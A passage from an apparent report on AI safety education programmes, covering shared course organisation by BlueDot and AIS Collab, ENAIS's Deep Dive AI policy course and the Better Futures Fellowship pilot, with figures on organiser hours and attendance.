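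The two of them may have been describing different groups. BlueDot heard from organisers who wanted their own version of its course, while AIS Collab attracts those willing to share one. Chris Leong, who had organised courses for AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, thought national groups would gain most from a shared course, then city groups, and university groups least, because students are already on campus and lose more by meeting online. In his experience, many more people are willing to lead discussions than to handle logistics. He had found scheduling painful even though it didn't take many hours.

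The German rounds fit Leong's guess about format, with about ten online groups and two to four in person in winter 2023, and eight online and one in person in summer 2024. The rounds don't settle whether centralising saves labour. AIS Collab Germany estimates that organising took roughly nine to ten hours for each person who finished, which it considers similar to other introductory programmes. A large saving should have produced a lower figure, but these were small early rounds, and the team reports that it had automated some of the administration by spring 2025. Nobody has published a comparison of the hours the same organiser spends on a course with and without the central team, which would answer Jones.

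BlueDot has since left this work to others. Landes told local groups in February 2026 that they could adapt BlueDot's courses without asking, provided they gave credit and used a different name. They could also have the software code and the facilitator training materials. But BlueDot would not host the software or run the training for them, two services that AIS Collab offers.

### Deep Dive

People who finish an introductory course often don't know what to do next. In June 2025, *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* (Orazbekov, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025) argued that this was a particular problem in AI governance, where graduates knew the basics but not enough about international regulation or geopolitics to think strategically. ENAIS ran Deep Dive with AI Safety Hungary as a second course for these graduates. In American course numbering, "201" is one level above the introductory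 "101".

Orazbekov, ENAIS's policy lead, wrote the syllabus with Rafael A, a fellow of the Talos programme for AI policy careers. They had considered adopting a draft syllabus on regulating AI by the research group Legal Priorities, but thought it would be most useful to lawyers in the United States. Their own syllabus compares approaches from around the world and covers national security, information warfare and technical alignment.

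The first version had eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading, and three optional sessions. By July the main course had grown to nine weeks. Participants afterwards had about three weeks, or longer if needed, to write a policy paper or complete another project.

Orazbekov, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025) reported in *Applications Now Open for Deep Dive* that they had received over 80 expressions of interest and more than a dozen applications to facilitate within a few weeks. They took this as confirmation of a real need. The response shows that people liked the idea, but filling in a form is a small commitment. Of the 118 people who applied to the German winter course, only 63 came to a session.

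Orazbekov and his colleagues said an earlier pilot had gone well, with lively discussions and original student papers, but did not say how many people took part. Applications for the first official cohorts closed on 13 July, and the course was due to start about a week later. No attendance figures, completion rate or collection of student papers from those cohorts has been found, and ENAIS had posted no results on the EA Forum by April 2026.

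### A fellowship on better futures

In June 2026 AIS Collab (2026) announced its latest known round, the pilot of the Better Futures Fellowship. The course, which again isn't introductory, is for people considering work on how good the future will be if humanity survives. The syllabus draws on research by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at the Forethought Institute, who argue that this question gets far less attention than survival. Forethought commented on the course but doesn't run it.

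*Applications Open* (ENAIS, 2026) set the dates as 31 August to 1 November, three weeks later than first planned. Groups of four to eight people would spend five weeks on discussion and four on a project. Every fellow had to produce something public, which made the final project compulsory, as AIS Collab Germany had recommended for the introductory course. Applicants needed some background in AI safety or effective altruism.

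No results from the fellowship are known yet, and no introductory round has come to light since the one that ended in March 2026.
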